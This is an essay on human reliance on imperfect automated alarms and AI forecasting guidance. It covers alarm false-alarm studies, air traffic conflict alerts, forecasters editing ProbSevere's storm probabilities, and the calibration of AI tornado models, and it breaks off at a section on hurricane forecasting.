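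Missed events do different harm from false alarms. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is staying passive while it is silent. (Reliance usually has a broader meaning that covers both.) False alarms should make people less willing to act on an alarm, because they lower the chance that it is real. Misses should make people less willing to trust silence, so they have to keep checking the raw data, which takes attention away from other work.

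An operator can reasonably doubt a system's alarms and still trust its silence. The imaginary tornado alarm had a 14% chance of being right when it sounded, but its silence was wrong only about once in 470 times. Yet Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, cite several experiments in which false alarms also made people less willing to trust silence, perhaps because participants judged the system as a whole.

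People may also keep responding to alarms they should ignore. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an earlier experiment that suggested Meyer's distinction, students looked for a visual signal with the help of an on/off warning. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout. Warnings were hardest to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging. A controller who knows that an alert is usually wrong may still find a flashing label beside an aircraft hard to ignore.

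### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered the alarms roughly as often as they were true, which is known as probability matching. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the paper, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed how often students responded, but only modestly.

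Matching the share of alarms one answers to the share that are true leads to fewer correct responses than a fixed rule, though it looks like a reasonable compromise. Suppose 75 of 100 alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. A person who answers all 100 is right 75 times. A person who answers 75 at random is right 62.5 times on average, answering 56.25 of the true alarms and ignoring 6.25 of the false ones.

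The loss from matching can be much larger when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Suppose that only 25 of the 100 alarms are true, with the earlier penalties of 1 for each response and 20 for each real event that nobody responds to. Answering every alarm gives a total penalty of 100, and ignoring every alarm gives 500. A matcher answers 25 alarms at random, for a penalty of 25, and on average misses 18.75 of the 25 real events, for another 375, which makes 400 in total. Any random mixture of answering and ignoring has an expected penalty between 100 and 500, so it can never beat the better of the two fixed rules.

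This argument assumes that the person cannot tell which alarms are true. If she could use other evidence to pick out the 25 true alarms, her total loss would be only 25, a quarter of the loss under the best fixed rule. A low response rate may therefore reflect poor or very good judgement, depending on which alarms the person ignores.

People who match seem to be following a mistaken intuition. In the experiments reported in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009), people matched even with money at stake and no pattern to exploit. But many of them rated the fixed rule as better once the experimenters described it, so explaining the rule to operators might help.

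Manzey and colleagues found much less matching than Bliss and colleagues had. They ran four experiments with 256 participants in all. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. The alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the sound ones in every group. The groups differed only in the base rate of faults, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

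Average response rates rose with the share of true alarms, much as they would if students were matching, but few individual students did so. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and 3 answered nearly all. Of the 21 whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time, 16 answered nearly all. Averages alone can therefore suggest matching even when most people answer nearly all of their alarms or almost none.

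The students who ignored most of their alarms may have been acting sensibly. They lost two points whether they missed a faulty container or reworked a sound one, so ignoring alarms that were mostly false was the best policy, and it left them more time to order supplies. If a miss could mean a collision, an air traffic controller would have good reason to answer alarms that were true 30% of the time, so professionals would probably ignore such alarms less readily than the students did.

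In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check each alarm against raw data before responding, and far fewer alarms went unanswered. This was still true in a third experiment that made checking harder, although extra workload in a fourth did affect the result. Controllers can normally check an alert against the radar screen, which shows both aircraft.

### Conflict alerts at US control centres

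In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect among working controllers. They examined the radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts at US en route centres, judged whether each alert was true or false, and checked for a course change that would show a response. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

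Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that frequent false alerts led controllers to ignore true ones. Centres with the most false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but the team found no evidence that the unanswered ones were true, and controllers there responded no more slowly. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts at five facilities and reports that losses of separation were no more common at facilities with more false alerts.

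Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. They were watching the traffic themselves, so they did not depend on the alert to find conflicts and could tell which alerts to ignore. Ruskin and colleagues credit the controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task, and mention that false alerts may even sharpen awareness of the traffic. This last idea is still a hypothesis, because the radar tracks don't show what a controller was thinking.

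Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert algorithms needed no substantial change, while Allendoerfer and colleagues had wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. Their figures are less contradictory than they look, because the 81–87% in the earlier study includes alerts about real conflicts that the controller was already handling. Wickens and colleagues would have counted those alerts as true. Such alerts may interrupt a controller at a bad moment without making her ignore the next one.

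The field study is better evidence about working controllers than any of the student experiments, but it compares only five centres, and even at the worst of them 42% of alerts were true. Some systems have a far lower share of true alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* examined 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace (2024) over 11 months, and expert reviewers classified 313 of them as false. A controller there could work for months without seeing a true alert, and the American results are little help in predicting how she would respond to one.

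In the American results, when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert but were less likely to act when one came. They most need help with these conflicts, because they can learn least from their own view of the traffic.

### Alarms with more than two levels

An on/off alarm gives the operator the same signal whenever the evidence of danger exceeds a threshold, however strong that evidence is. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alternative, the likelihood alarm display, which shows the operator roughly how likely the danger is. A common version has two thresholds, with an amber warning above the first and a red alarm above the second.

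Participants did a tracking task while monitoring four numbers on a display for signs of an event. The graded alarm helped them divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. But the study had only four participants, which makes it more a demonstration than a test, and the graded alarm had an advantage over an on/off alarm only when the workload was high.

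Likelihood is different from urgency. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended conflict alerts that become more conspicuous as time runs out. Such alerts would indicate how soon a controller must act, but not how likely the conflict is. A conflict three minutes away may be more likely than one 30 seconds away that is about to resolve itself.

Early cockpit tests of graded alerts were discouraging. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe (2007) in which student pilots used a traffic display with imperfect alerts. More false alerts made the pilots less willing to act on an alert, and grading the alerts brought no clear benefit. In a dissertation supervised by Wickens, Colcombe found that lowering the alert threshold worsened participants' tracking and memory on their other tasks, and that grading the alerts did not make up for this. Sounds also drew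 attention to the alert and away from the other tasks. But the alert levels in the Wickens and Colcombe experiment represented different distances between aircraft, so it may not have been a fair test of showing likelihood.

The Berlin laboratory of Manzey and colleagues had more success with its simulated chemical plant. Sixty people used either an on/off alarm or a graded one with the same lower threshold, so both systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The graded system split these into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, 14 of which were correct. Half of the participants in each group could check the raw data.

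Without access to the raw data, users of the on/off alarm answered 67% of their alerts. Users of the graded alarm answered 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. With the graded alarm, the cry-wolf effect persisted mainly for amber warnings, where ignoring an alert was less likely to mean missing a fault.

When participants could check the alerts, grading no longer improved accuracy, because both groups made equally few wrong decisions. But users of the graded alarm did less checking. They checked 92% of the amber warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and acted on the other red alarms at once, while users of the on/off alarm checked 92% of all their alerts. As a result, the graded group completed more supply orders. Grading might likewise mainly save time for a controller who can already see the traffic on radar.

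A later experiment at the same laboratory asked whether more levels would be better still. Sixty students, of whom 59 entered the analysis, each used one of four systems, with no way to check the alerts:

| System | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|
| On/off, low threshold | 43% |
| On/off, higher threshold | 69% |
| Two levels of alert | 29% and 88% |
| Three levels of alert | 18%, 50% and 88% |

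The on/off alarm with the higher threshold did best. It missed more faulty containers than the other systems, but its users responded to almost every alarm, so together they missed the fewest faults. Three levels of alert led to better decisions than the low-threshold on/off alarm, but two levels did not significantly improve them, despite the earlier success. Students with three levels mostly simplified them. Ten of the 14 ignored most of the lowest warnings, and half responded to nearly all of the middle ones, as if they were alarms.

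This result is not a good reason to raise the threshold of a conflict alert. The students again faced equal penalties for missing a faulty container and repairing a sound one, which makes the best threshold 50%. The winning alarm suited those penalties well because it stayed silent for cases with an 18% chance of a fault and sounded for those at 50% and 88%. If the penalty for a miss were 20 times that for a response, the students should have responded to the 18% cases too, and an alarm that stayed silent for them would have been dangerous.

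Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, point out that designers have no guidance on setting a warning threshold beyond the assumption that false alarms and misses matter equally. They ran a laboratory experiment to measure how much people value warnings with different rates of each error. That approach could give designers a better starting point, although what participants will pay for a good signal in a laboratory is a poor guide to how much harm a mid-air collision would do.

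The students in Berlin also had far more practice than real work provides. In the last experiment, 30% of the containers were faulty, a new one arrived every six seconds, and a sound marked each mistake during 100 practice cases. The experimenters then showed the students exactly how often each kind of alert had been right. Controllers see few real conflicts, and when they intervene, they seldom learn whether the aircraft would otherwise have lost separation. They would find it very hard to learn from experience how often an amber warning is right.

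## US storm warnings: forecasters who edit a machine's first guess

American storm forecasters have tried a system in which a computer drafts each warning with a probability attached, and the forecaster edits the draft before it goes out. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, can answer or ignore a conflict alert but cannot correct it. Researchers can compare the forecasters' edited warnings with the drafts to see whether the edits helped.

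The National Weather Service (NWS) warns of tornadoes and severe thunderstorms by drawing a polygon on a map. The polygon does not move with the storm, and everyone inside it gets the same warning. Forecasters update the storm's position only every 15 to 20 minutes on average, according to *Correcting, Improving, and Verifying Automated Guidance in a New Warning Paradigm* (Harrison, 2018).

From 2014 to 2017, forecasters tested a possible successor, Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI), at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma. The testbed belongs to NOAA, the parent agency of the NWS. PHI draws an outline that moves with the storm, updating about every two minutes, and a plume ahead of it that shows the probability of severe weather at each place in its path. "Severe" means a tornado, hail at least 2.5 cm across, or gusts of about 93 km/h or more. Forecasters could not redraw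 a dozen storms by hand every two minutes, so the trials included automated guidance, which from 2015 came mainly from a model called ProbSevere.

### How ProbSevere gives a storm a probability

NOAA developed ProbSevere with CIMSS, a satellite research institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to Harrison, the version used in the trials searches a radar map for peaks in echo strength of at least 35 dBZ and widens an outline around each peak until it covers at least 20 km². Each outline gets an identification number, which is meant to stay with the same storm from one scan to the next.

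Five measurements go into the probability. Radar provides an estimate of the largest hail size. Satellite images show how fast the cloud top is growing and turning to ice. A short-range weather model provides the instability of the air and the change in wind with height.

ProbSevere combined these with a naive Bayesian classifier, called "naive" because it treats the measurements as independent. It starts with the chance that any storm will be severe, then raises or lowers the odds according to how much more or less common each measurement is among severe storms than among the rest. Suppose 10% of storms turn severe, and two measurements are each three times as common among severe storms. The classifier gives 50%, but if the second measurement only repeats the first, the right answer is 25%. Cloud growth and ice formation both partly reflect the same updraught's strength, so the classifier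 can count evidence twice, as a forecaster can.

Sources differ on the period that the probability covers. Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues (2016), in *Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance in the 2015 Hazardous Weather Testbed*, give it as the next 60 minutes. James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, give 90 minutes, and Harrison gives 120. Changes between versions may explain some of the difference. A forecaster who applied a two-hour probability to the next hour would overstate the immediate danger.

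A single probability also doesn't show when a storm will be dangerous. A dying storm may be dangerous for ten more minutes, while a growing one may become dangerous only after forty, so the forecasters had to estimate how the probability would change during the warning. In 2015 and 2016, the software's default for every storm was a straight line from the current probability down to zero at the end of the warning. For 2017, Harrison replaced that line with the average forecast of several machine-learning models trained to predict how ProbSevere's probabilities change over a storm's life.

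### Four levels of automation

Forecasters could accept, reject or edit a drafted storm. They could change its outline, speed, direction, duration and probability trend, as well as a written discussion that went out with the warning. A slider let them hide all storms above or below a chosen probability.

Karstens, Correia and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*, sort the possible combinations into four levels:

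| Level | Outline | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual forecast | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2. Forecaster geometry | Forecaster | At least one element left to the machine |
| 3. Automated geometry | Machine | At least one element changed by the forecaster |
| 4. Automated forecast | Machine | Machine |

Their paper covers all four years. Each trial ran for three weeks in the spring storm season, with two or three forecasters a week. That made 30 participants in all, although three of the nine in 2017 had taken part before. The forecasters worked on archived storms, replayed as if live, and on real storms as they happened, while the software logged their actions. Emergency managers joined in 2015 and broadcasters in 2016. Both groups received the forecasts and made simulated decisions, such as whether to sound the sirens.

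In 2015 forecasters made about 60% of their forecasts manually and split the rest between levels 2 and 3. In 2016 they made more than 80% at level 3. The mix was a little more even in 2017, but level 3 was still the most common. Level 4 does not appear in these figures because it involves no action by the forecaster.

The software around ProbSevere changed a great deal over those years, while the model's fundamentals hardly changed, so the figures may not show growing trust in the model. In 2015 the tornado guidance outlined so many patches of rotation that forecasters deleted the outlines and started again. From 2016 they drew every tornado outline by hand, and the later figures cover only hazards that the machine could have outlined. A flaw in the 2016 software also discarded forecasters' changes to the shape of an automated outline when they issued the forecast. Some of that year's level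 3 forecasts were therefore failed attempts at level 2. Harrison reports that more than a third of new PHI warnings in 2016 began with a hand-drawn outline, a figure that presumably includes the tornadoes.

When forecasters worked at levels 2 and 3, they usually kept the machine's outline, changing it in only 10–20% of cases. They changed the speed and direction in 40–50% of cases, and they rewrote the discussion and altered the probability trend more than 80% of the time. But their use of ProbSevere's own probability as a starting value rose from about 5% in 2016 to 30% in 2017, which Karstens and colleagues attribute to the better trend forecasts.

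Forecasters also tended to take full control of the most dangerous storms and leave the weak ones to the machine. This lets them focus on the dangerous storms when they are busy. However, appropriate reliance depends on whether the forecaster or ProbSevere is more accurate for a particular storm, and nobody had shown that ProbSevere was least accurate for the most severe ones.

In the 2015 trial, the emergency managers saw only probabilities and tried to work out whether each one amounted to a warning, because their operating plans required a yes or no. In the 2016 trial, forecasters therefore set the probability at which the plume became a warning. The thresholds they chose varied widely and drifted down during the week. Participants suggested that a lower threshold might suit days with a major outbreak. Under the cost-loss rule, this makes sense if a missed storm would do more damage on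 such a day, but not if the storms are merely more likely to be severe, because the probability already includes that.

A high threshold could also produce a small warning far down the storm's path that took effect well after the forecaster issued it. This happened, for example, when the threshold was 80% and the probability was not due to pass that level for another 25 minutes. For 2017 the developers removed the choice of threshold and made the warning cover the whole plume, out to where the probability was near zero. Forecasters still decided which storms deserved a warning and which only a milder advisory. About two-thirds of what they issued were warnings, but the share ranged from 50% to 95% between forecasters.

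### Better probabilities with worse scores

The first trial, reported in *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2015), tested forecasts for two hailstorm events. According to the later paper by Karstens and colleagues, automated guidance could give more reliable probabilities than forecasters did and less false-alarm area (warned ground where nothing severe happens), but it did worse on the traditional measures.

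A hypothetical storm shows how all of this can be true. Hail falls on 100 km², and one person reports it from every 10 km², so there are ten reports. A forecaster draws a 400 km² polygon that covers 90 km² of the hail. The machine's map gives 100 km² a 60% chance of hail, another 200 km² a 15% chance and a further 200 km² a 5% chance. Hail falls on 60, 30 and 10 km² of those areas, respectively, so the map is perfectly calibrated. To score the map in the traditional way, somebody has to pick a threshold and turn the map into a polygon.

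| Warning | Area | Reports inside | False-alarm area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's polygon | 400 km² | 9 of 10 | 310 km² |
| Machine's map, cut at 10% | 300 km² | 9 of 10 | 210 km² |
| Machine's map, cut at 50% | 100 km² | 6 of 10 | 40 km² |

With a 50% threshold, the map has far less false-alarm area but misses four reports. Traditional scoring counts those misses but ignores the size of the polygon. A warning counts as correct if a single report falls anywhere inside it, so large polygons score well. In the 2015 evaluation, false-alarm area and the traditional scores also both fell as the threshold rose, and the paper attributed the lower scores to the scoring method. That criticism has merit, but missed hailstorms are still real failures to warn. If misses do serious harm, the 10% threshold is better than the 50% one, and in this example it also beats the forecaster.

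In 2014, the forecasters' own probabilities were worse overall than if they had always quoted the base rate. The reliability diagram, which Harrison reproduces, shows that their low probabilities were somewhat reliable, but their medium and high ones were much too high. The machine's high probabilities were also too high, though by much less. However, there were only six forecasters, all new to giving such probabilities. The diagram also counts an event wherever radar estimated hail of at least an inch, and the hail guidance that year used the same radar estimate, which probably gave the machine an advantage.

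### What the machine can do if someone picks the storms

Harrison also tested how well ProbSevere's outlines would have worked as warnings between April and June 2015. He assumed that forecasters knew which storms would produce a report of severe weather, warned only on those and left everything else to the machine. These automated plumes covered 80% of the reports at the moment the severe weather struck, compared with 78% for the NWS warnings. At lead times of 20 to 40 minutes, the plumes covered 15 to 20 percentage points more reports than the NWS warnings.

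The comparison favored the plumes, however. They lasted 77 minutes on average, against 45 for the real warnings, and their median area was 3,525 km², against 1,430 km². More importantly, Harrison's imaginary forecasters chose the storms perfectly, while the NWS forecasters had to choose without knowing what would happen. ProbSevere had tracked about 1.5 million storm outlines in those three months, and fewer than 1% of them belonged to a storm with a report. Harrison therefore left overall false alarms out of the comparison. His result suggests that the machine can draw and move a warning about as well as people do, but choosing the storm remains the harder part of the job.

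### Did the edits help?

Harrison, Karstens and McGovern (2017), in *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance*, reported that forecasters in the first three trials had trouble understanding the basis of the automated guidance, which led to "frequent, and sometimes detrimental, adjustments". The analysis was preliminary, and the conference abstract gives no figure for how often edits did harm.

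Harrison's thesis offers a direct test from 2017. Nine forecasters worked through three archived outbreaks with 41 severe weather reports and issued 2,428 plumes for 186 automated storm outlines. Harrison made three versions of every plume. The first was the forecaster's own. The second removed any margin that the forecaster had added around the storm, and the third removed every edit to the outline and its motion. He then counted how many plumes contained the report at the time of the severe weather:

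| Version of the plume | Share containing the report |
|---|---|
| As the forecaster issued it | 75% |
| Without the added margin | 69% |
| Automation only | 70% |

The forecasters did add value, as Harrison concludes, but the whole gain at that moment came from making the warnings bigger. Without the margin, their edited plumes were no better than the machine's. A larger outline will contain more reports whoever draws it, and the comparison did not measure how much extra ground the forecasters warned unnecessarily. Adding a margin does not necessarily require a forecaster either. When Harrison applied a fixed 5 km margin to every plume in the 2015 data, the share containing the report rose from about 80% to 89%.

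Results at longer lead times were mixed. Between 20 and 30 minutes before the severe weather, the unedited plumes caught more reports, while beyond 35 minutes the forecasters' versions generally did better. Little data supports the second finding, because only 47 warnings lasted longer than 45 minutes. Plumes for the same storm also closely resemble each other, so the 2,428 plumes amount to far fewer independent tests.

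The comparison also doesn't test the forecasters' choice of storms or warning durations, because all three versions kept both. The forecasters' durations were generally shorter than the machine recommended. If forecasters help most by ignoring an impressive storm that is about to collapse, the comparison would have missed that benefit.

Forecasters changed the probabilities often, but their figures differed from the machine's trend by a median of only about 3 percentage points, mostly upwards. Harrison takes this as a sign that they trusted the new guidance or agreed with it. The small difference may also reflect the choice of storms. The archived cases were violent, and nearly all the warned storms had a ProbSevere probability above 90%, which left little room to go higher. Because many of the changes were fine adjustments, a count of overrides would have overstated how much forecasters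 disagreed with the machine.

It is harder to say whether those changes made the probabilities more accurate. Harrison found a net improvement, although the machine's probabilities had better reliability and forecasters' low probabilities were much too low. But he measured accuracy against ProbSevere's own later probabilities, not against the weather. A forecaster who correctly predicted that a storm would weaken would have scored worse if ProbSevere kept giving it 90%. The editing panel's label, "forecast confidence", was another problem. Forecasters seem to have lowered their probabilities for later times partly because they felt less sure, whereas the machine's probabilities were predictions of how dangerous the storm would look.

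Like the radiologists who read X-rays alongside an AI, the forecasters also got much of their information from a source the machine had already used, in this case the radar data that went into ProbSevere. Ling, James and colleagues found in 2016 that forecasters took the guidance as confirmation when it agreed with their own analysis, and went with their own analysis when it did not. Guidance used this way can raise a forecaster's confidence but will seldom correct a mistake. But the forecasters relied more on the machine's probabilities for lightning, which they had little experience forecasting. They worried that novices would do the same with every hazard.

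### The work of supervising a machine

Editing a computer's first guess saved forecasters time. Harrison reports that in 2016 a new PHI warning took a minute longer to make by hand than with the guidance, and each update took about 45 seconds longer. Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues (2014) report in *Findings from the 2014 Hazardous Weather Testbed Probabilistic Hazard Information Experiment* that the six forecasters in the first trial found the work manageable up to about four or five hazards at a time, and wanted a computer to supply first guesses beyond that.

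James and colleagues measured the workload of the nine forecasters in 2016 with a standard NASA questionnaire. The average was 46.6 out of 100, but scores differed by as much as 70.8 points. Each update took forecasters about 163 seconds for a severe thunderstorm, 189 for lightning and 303 for a tornado. Tornadoes were the only hazard without automated outlines, which may explain part of the difference. They also demand finer work, because the forecasters were circling small areas of rotation rather than whole storms.

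The guidance was among the main causes of forecasters' workload. When two storms merged or one split, the program often gave the result a new identification number, and the forecaster's edits disappeared with the old number. Sometimes the number changed even though the storm had hardly changed. Ling and colleagues describe forecasters watching the automated outlines for odd behaviour and repeatedly deciding whether to take control. The developers later made the software keep an edited storm until the forecaster had repaired the track, and in 2017 they added a program that prevented many of the needless breaks in storm tracks.

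Such tracking failures are a good reason to take over from a machine, but they don't show that its probabilities are wrong. Forecasters told the researchers that unreliable tracking had put them off the guidance. Bad tracking could therefore lead forecasters to underrely on a probability even when it is excellent.

### What a testbed cannot show

The forecasters in these trials had applied to take part, had a few days to learn the system and knew that researchers were watching. They expected severe weather, and the archived days included it. Overreliance on a machine's low probabilities requires months of quiet shifts in which they nearly always prove right, followed by a night when one is wrong. A two-hour session on a famous outbreak cannot reproduce those conditions or show whether forecasters slowly lose the habit of reading the radar for themselves, as Patriot crews lost some of their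 skill at tracking aircraft.

False alarms and misses in the Norman trials had no consequences for the public, and forecasters may set a different threshold when they have to answer for the result. The software also kept changing because the trials were meant to improve it, so differences between years cannot show how forecasters' behaviour develops with experience. Karstens and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers and present their findings largely as hypotheses for stricter experiments.

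### From the trials to the forecast office

A stricter experiment in 2022 used a different system, Warn-on-Forecast. This experimental NOAA model runs 18 parallel forecasts of the storms in one region, up to six hours ahead, and starts a new set every half hour. Machine-learning models turn its output into the probability that each predicted storm will bring a tornado, large hail or severe wind. Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, randomly divided participants into two groups, which drew one-hour outlooks for real storms. Both groups could see Warn-on-Forecast, but only one was meant to use the machine-learning probabilities. Each group included two NWS forecasters and four to six others, mostly researchers.

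The outlooks made with the machine-learning guidance were better for all three hazards on several measures, and participants who rated the outlooks the next day also preferred the ones made with the guidance. The group with the guidance was not significantly more confident, and it reported looking at more products. Charts explaining the probabilities helped participants understand them but took extra time. The control group was only on its honour not to look at the guidance, but any cheating would have made the two groups more alike, so it cannot explain the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that the guidance helps forecasters, but it did not test whether forecasters improve on the guidance, because it had no outlooks drawn by the machine alone for comparison.

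Forecasters now have a tool called TORP, which estimates the chance of a tornado from a single radar's data. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* (2023) presents it as a possible replacement for the older detection program on the national radar network. TORP uses a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Forecasters evaluated it at the testbed in 2021. The University of Oklahoma (2025), whose researchers developed TORP, reports that NWS forecasters receive its probabilities in real time and that these have influenced warning decisions.

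TORP was trained on 166,145 radar samples, of which 10.4% were tornadic. If only 1% of the rotations a forecaster sees in practice produced a tornado, an uncorrected 50% from such a model would correspond to an actual probability of about 8%. Forecasters therefore need to know whether the probabilities match what happens on their own shifts, even if the model distinguished tornadic from non-tornadic rotations well in testing.

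ProbSevere has moved furthest into daily use. The National Weather Service (NWS) has used it widely since 2016, according to *ProbSevere version 3*. The third version has four machine-learning models, one each for hail, wind and tornadoes and one for any of the three. It became an operational NOAA product in August 2025, according to CIMSS's *ProbSevere v3*. The NWS's *Upgrade of Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor (MRMS) to version 12.3* (2025) describes version 3's probabilities as more statistically reliable than those of version 2, which here means better calibrated.

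Forecasters in 2026 use a different model from the one whose first guesses they edited in Norman, so widening the margin or adding a few percentage points may no longer help. As the first guess becomes better calibrated, an edit based on the same radar data the model used is more likely to make it worse. Information from a spotter's phone call is still worth adding because the model's input does not include it.

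## AI guidance for tornadoes and hurricanes: when forecasters believe it

In the testbed trials, forecasters had a few days to learn ProbSevere while researchers watched. Much other AI guidance reaches forecast offices without such an introduction, and forecasters have to decide for themselves whether to believe it.

In May 2024, the National Weather Service office in Pittsburgh had to decide whether to trust a forecast from an AI model called Nadocast. The model gave a 3% to 5% chance of tornadoes southwest of the city two days later, and the chance seemed to rise as the day approached. The forecasters searched the weather data for a reason and found nothing worrying. Matthew Kramar, the office's science and operations officer, recalled thinking that the forecast had "got to be out to lunch". Three tornadoes followed on 11 May, and six more on 17 May after Nadocast gave another small probability.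 Kramar told Morrison, a reporter for Pittsburgh's Public Source, that in hindsight the office probably should have issued some kind of alert.

Nadocast began as a hobby for Hempel, who explains in *Nadocast* that he wanted to chase tornadoes but knew nothing about meteorology. His program takes the output of conventional weather models, derives more than 17,000 quantities for each place and hour, and feeds them to a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It then gives the percentage chance of a tornado within 40 km of a given point.

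The Pittsburgh forecasters were probably looking at much of the same kind of model output that Nadocast uses, so their failure to find a reason for its 3% was weak evidence against that figure. They could reasonably suspect a fault in the program, but they had little separate information pointing to a quiet day.

Kramar now finishes his own analysis before he looks at the AI map, which keeps the AI's figure from influencing his first judgement. If the two agree, he feels "pretty good" about his reasoning, and if they don't, he asks himself why. Asking why is an improvement on what researchers saw in the testbed, where forecasters tended to go with their own analysis when the guidance contradicted it. The routine is weaker when the two agree, because Kramar and the AI can make the same mistake if the weather models behind both forecasts are wrong, and nothing prompts him to look again.

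On 29 April 2026 the atmosphere looked "eerily similar" to May 2024, and Kramar said that this time the office was prepared. Morrison does not report whether tornadoes followed, so it is unclear whether the change in the forecasters' behaviour helped. On 6 June 2026 six tornadoes touched down south of Pittsburgh. The singer Morgan Wallen cancelled a stadium concert in the city because of the threat, but the tornadoes had gone hours before he was due on stage. Another AI model had predicted storms near Pittsburgh a week earlier, which is enough notice to plan extra staff, but such a forecast is far too coarse to use in deciding whether to cancel a concert.

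### Was the 3% right?

Tornadoes on both days don't show that Nadocast's probabilities were much too low, because Kramar remembered those days for their tornadoes. If the two days had been picked in advance, were independent and each had a true 4% chance, tornadoes on both would be a 1 in 625 coincidence. But if Nadocast gave 4% on 50 days and was perfectly calibrated, two of those days would have tornadoes, and forecasters would have little reason to remember the other 48.

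The size of the area matters too. Suppose a region has room for ten separate circles of 40 km radius, each with a 4% chance of a tornado. If the circles were independent, the chance of a tornado in at least one would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Tornadoes tend to cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 4%. Counting the days with a tornado somewhere in the region therefore doesn't test Nadocast's percentage.

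A proper test needs many forecasts. In 100 forecasts of 3%, a calibrated model would see three events on average, but chance alone could easily produce any number from none to six. A model whose true frequency was 1% or 5% could produce most of the same counts. For n independent forecasts with a true frequency p, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. To pin down a frequency of 3% to within one percentage point, the office would need

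n = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,120 forecasts.

Halving the margin of error would take four times as many forecasts. The office would need about 320 forecasts even for an 80% chance of noticing that the true frequency was 6% and not 3%. If it received 20 such forecasts a year, collecting them would take 16 years, and the more precise test would take 56.

Pooling forecasts from the whole country is much faster, and Hempel set aside every Sunday in his data for such tests. But neighbouring points on the same day share the same weather, so a thousand points from one outbreak provide far less evidence than a thousand independent forecasts. The forecasts could also be well calibrated nationally but poorly calibrated in western Pennsylvania.

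The office could act before settling the question. Adding a forecaster to a shift costs little, so a 3% chance could justify it even if the true figure might be 1%. A tornado warning disrupts many more people and needs a higher probability. The sensible response to an unexplained 3% was probably to prepare and keep checking as the day approached.

### What makes guidance look trustworthy

In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) studied how forecasters judge a new product. Between October 2021 and May 2022, they interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters from 16 different offices for about 90 minutes each. Nine saw a neural network that predicts what form storms will take, such as a line or a rotating supercell, and seven saw a random forest that predicts severe hail. Both products were still in development. Each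 forecaster rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 after a short introduction, thought aloud while reading descriptions of six of its attributes, and then rated it again.

The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. Fourteen of the 16 forecasters found the product more trustworthy because of its verification record, which compares past forecasts with what happened. Thirteen found it more trustworthy because of a description of the technique, and 11 because of details of the training data. Eleven also trusted it more because of who developed it, partly because the team included people with forecasting experience. All nine who could explore the storm-type forecasts on an interactive map considered that an advantage.

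Little of what the forecasters read lowered their assessment. One wanted a longer training record. Two were wary because the developers had trained the neural network on one weather model's output and then applied it to another's. In a side comparison, the researchers described the product to some forecasters only as new guidance, without the word "AI", but this made no meaningful difference to the ratings.

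The forecasters also had a higher opinion of guidance that matched their own understanding of how storms behave. This is a reasonable check for gross errors, but it favours guidance that repeats what they already think. In Pittsburgh, Nadocast failed this check on days when it had useful information to add. Verification statistics are a better basis for trust, though not everyone found them easy to use. One forecaster correctly noticed that the hail product did well at low probabilities, but doubted their reading of the chart because older guidance usually does badly there.

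Interviews cannot show how much these forecasters would rely on the product during an outbreak, when they have little time and several storms to watch. One forecaster raised the hail product's rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with it before trusting it further. The ratings may have risen partly because the researchers supplied mostly favourable information and then asked again. No comparison group rated the product twice without reading about it. Cains and colleagues acknowledge that what people say they will do can differ from what they do, and suggest studying forecasters in training sessions and live operations.

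### AI models at the National Hurricane Center

Every six hours, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami publish a forecast of each storm's track and intensity (its strongest sustained wind) for up to five days ahead. After the season, the centre compares these forecasts and the models' forecasts with its best reconstruction of each storm.

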